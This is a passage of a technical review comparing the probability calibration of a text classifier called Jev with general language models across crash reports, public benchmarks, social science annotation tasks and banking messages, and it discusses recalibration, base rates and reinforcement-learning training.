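Rafe and Das fitted corrections on half of the 400 reports and tested them on the other half, repeating this 50 times. ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069 with either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, and Platt scaling brought the slope to 0.97. Each coder spent about 3.4 hours on the human labels used for these corrections.

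They also fitted a separate Platt correction for each of the 11 questions with at least 20 positive labels, and calibration improved on ten of them. The exception was vehicle defects, where Jev missed almost half of the true cases. The other five questions had too few positive labels for a separate correction.

Changing the threshold couldn't fix some of Jev's mistakes. Its F1 was only 0.52 for driving the wrong way and 0.69 for vehicle defects, and choosing the best threshold on half of the reports didn't raise either score on the other half. The reports often contained the information needed to answer correctly, since at least one of the general models scored above 0.80 on three of Jev's four weakest questions.

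Rafe and Das recalibrated only Jev. Fable 5.1's probabilities were also too moderate, and it separated true cases from false ones better than Jev did, so it would probably have kept the better Brier score if they had recalibrated both.

### Tests on many datasets

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, ranging from film reviews to moderation. They sent the same requests to two open general models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probabilities of the label tokens with reasoning turned off. Each ECE below is calculated from all answers of one kind.

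| Questions | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between options | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One yes/no question | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes/no questions, one per label | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

An ECE of 0.028 over almost 280,000 answers is good, but three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers. When every dataset counts equally and yes/no questions are included, Jev's average ECE is 0.074 and Qwen's is 0.075. Qwen, an ordinary chat model, was therefore about as well calibrated as Jev on the average dataset when its probabilities were read in the right way. Results on moderation were also mixed, as Jev had the lower calibration error on ToxiGen (0.046 against 0.084) and Qwen had the lower error on OpenAI's moderation data (0.021 against 0.036).

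On Choice questions, Jev was overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets, and most overconfident on those where it was often wrong. On a set of messages labelled by emotion, for example, its accuracy was 58.5% and its ECE was 0.279. Its best results may also make it look better than it is. Jev did better on the calculation-heavy subjects in MMLU than on the others, while both open models did worse on them. The most likely explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions.

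The pattern is different for yes/no questions. Jev's average probability of yes was 47% where 52% of the true answers were yes, but 21% where only 4% were. Deußer and colleagues explain the second figure by noting that Jev judges each of 28 emotions in isolation, so it can't account for the fact that a message usually expresses only one or two. Jev also overstated the probabilities of rare labels in the crash reports. These errors would all fit a model whose default probability of yes is somewhat below 50% and doesn't fall enough when yes is rare.

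*TypedBench* (2026) found the opposite error, underconfidence, when Jev judged whether messages were phishing. Jev was right 98.4% of the time, but its calibration error, measured without bins, was 0.123. Overconfidence can account for very little of that error because Jev made so few mistakes.

### Social science labels

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared Jev with 19 general models on harder tasks, such as identifying humour, ideology and persuasion. Ibrahim and Zaki registered their hypotheses in advance. Jev's median accuracy was 61% on the 15 tasks in the main comparison.

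They had predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than all 19 models. Its median ECE was 0.157, lower than that of the stated confidence of 16 of them, but three Claude models did better: Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Sonnet 5 (0.075). *Typed Decision Models* also reports that temperature scaling alone put some of the cheap general models ahead of Jev.

The figure of 0.157 needs a correction that the paper doesn't make, because it was calculated from the confidence value that Jev returned rather than the probability of the chosen label. If the confidence value follows the documented formula, it is lower than that probability. With three options, for instance, a probability of 0.80 becomes a confidence of 0.70. Since Jev is usually overconfident on questions of this kind, using the lower value may well make it look better calibrated than it is.

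The spread between tasks is more informative than the median. On a task that asked how much empathy a reply showed, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those were right, about the same as the base rate of 37%. On features of Indian English, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected unusually poor calibration, Jev's ECE was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models tested. A user could not have predicted from the tasks themselves on which of the two to trust Jev's confidence.

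The general models' calibration ranking also reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol was the well-calibrated one on the crash reports, but its median ECE on the social science tasks was 0.233, over three times Fable 5.1's. The two studies used different prompts, and the second ran Sol at low reasoning effort, so the reversal has more than one possible cause. Still, it is a good reason not to judge any of these models' calibration in one use by results from another.

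Jev is useful even when its probabilities are imperfect, because it is cheap. Labelling all 7,977 items cost $0.21, compared with up to $63 for a general model. Ibrahim and Zaki also tried keeping Jev's more confident labels and sending the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of Gemini's cost.

### Banking messages and a fair die

Smaller tests deserve less weight, but a larger study supports one of them. Verne ran Jev on 1,232 banking messages and found 79.5% accuracy and 88.1% mean confidence, a gap of 8.6 points. Deußer and colleagues' test on 3,076 messages from Banking77, which has 77 labels, gave almost the same result, with 79.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.087.

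Verne also found that Jev gave the correct label a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of cases, or about 76 messages. This doesn't contradict the crash study, which used yes/no questions. With dozens of options, giving each at least 0.01 would use up most of the probability, so rounding some to zero is almost unavoidable. A zero from Jev is best read as a small probability rather than an impossibility.

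Another informal test is to ask Jev how a fair die will land. This is attractive because each face is known to have a probability of one in six, so the test doesn't need human labels, which can be disputed. If Jev gave a six a probability of 0.40, it would be miscalibrated on die rolls.

Whether Jev passes or fails, a die question would be weak evidence of its calibration on forum messages. The question contains no evidence about the outcome, whereas a classifier has to weigh evidence in the text. Repeating the question a thousand times adds almost nothing, because Jev gives nearly the same answer each time, so the test checks only one point on the reliability diagram. A model could pass because it has learned that dice are fair and still give 0.99 to labels that are right 80% of the time.

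A question about a die can reveal a bias towards certain options. If the probabilities change when the faces appear in a different order, the order probably affects other answers too. *Typed Decision Models* gives direct evidence that wording affects Jev's answers. When an experiment swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two descriptions without changing the descriptions themselves, Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581.

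### Can one model be calibrated for every user?

Molas argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no fixed model can be calibrated on every user's data. Suppose two forums send Jev the same borderline message with the same question. On one forum, 80% of such messages break a rule, and on the other 20% do. Because the requests are identical, Jev has to return the same probability for both, so it must be miscalibrated on at least one forum. If it returns 0.50, it is calibrated over the two forums combined but off by 30 percentage points on each.

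In practice, pooling data does seem to hide poor calibration on individual benchmarks. *Typed Decision Models* cites a study that used Jev to detect misbehaviour by AI models. Jev's ECE was 0.047 when all the benchmarks were pooled, but the median ECE for a single benchmark was 0.168, because Jev's average probability didn't match each benchmark's base rate. A vendor that tests on pooled data could therefore honestly report good calibration even if few of its customers would get it.

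Users can narrow the gap by giving Jev more information. When Rafe and Das noticed that it was counting police pursuits as aggressive driving, they added an exclusion to the question, and its average probability on 13 reports of pursuits fell from 0.40 to 0.16. This works for differences in what a label means. Differences in base rate are harder to handle, since users often don't know their own rate, and it isn't clear that Jev would use it properly if they did.

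The argument applies to every fixed classifier, however its developer trained it, so it is no objection to RLCD in particular.

Users don't need Jev's probabilities to be calibrated out of the box if it ranks their cases well, because they can label a few hundred cases and correct the probabilities themselves, as Molas also suggests. The crash study supports this, and so does Banking77, where the most confident half of the answers were 96% accurate. But the ranking was poor on the empathy task, where high confidence carried almost no information, so a correction could only pull the probabilities down towards the base rate. Labels from someone else's data may not help much either, because the best temperature for Jev differs widely between workloads.

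For most users, the practical value of Jev's training depends on how well its probabilities rank their cases. They will need some labels anyway, at least to check that ranking.

### What the tests say about reinforcement learning

Outsiders can't isolate the effect of RLCD because there is no public supervised model trained from the same checkpoint and on the same data as Jev. Jev differs from Qwen3.8-27B and the Claude models in its training objective, its data, and probably its size and architecture. Any of these differences could explain a gap in calibration.

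The tests do rule out some simple claims. If TypeSafe describes its training accurately, reinforcement learning doesn't always push a model's probabilities to 0 and 1, because Jev's were too moderate on the crash reports. Training for calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration either, as the results on the empathy and emotion tasks show. And a model can do as well as Jev without RLCD, given Qwen's average ECE and Sol's result on the crash reports.

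The closest thing to a controlled test uses a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Ibrahim and Zaki compared an independent developer's attempt at RLCD on this base model with the same model without that training. The attempt used the same reward as *SanSi*, which on average follows the gradient of the Brier score. Training raised the median F1, averaged over the labels, from 0.278 to 0.361 and lowered the median ECE from 0.144 to 0.128.

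Reinforcement learning with a proper reward improved this model's labels without harming its calibration. ECE fell so little that the better labels alone could explain it, and the trained model almost never gave a confidence of 0.9 or higher. The baseline was also the model without this training. Training with cross-entropy on the same examples has the same ideal solution and might have done as well or better. The developer's reward may also have little in common with TypeSafe's.
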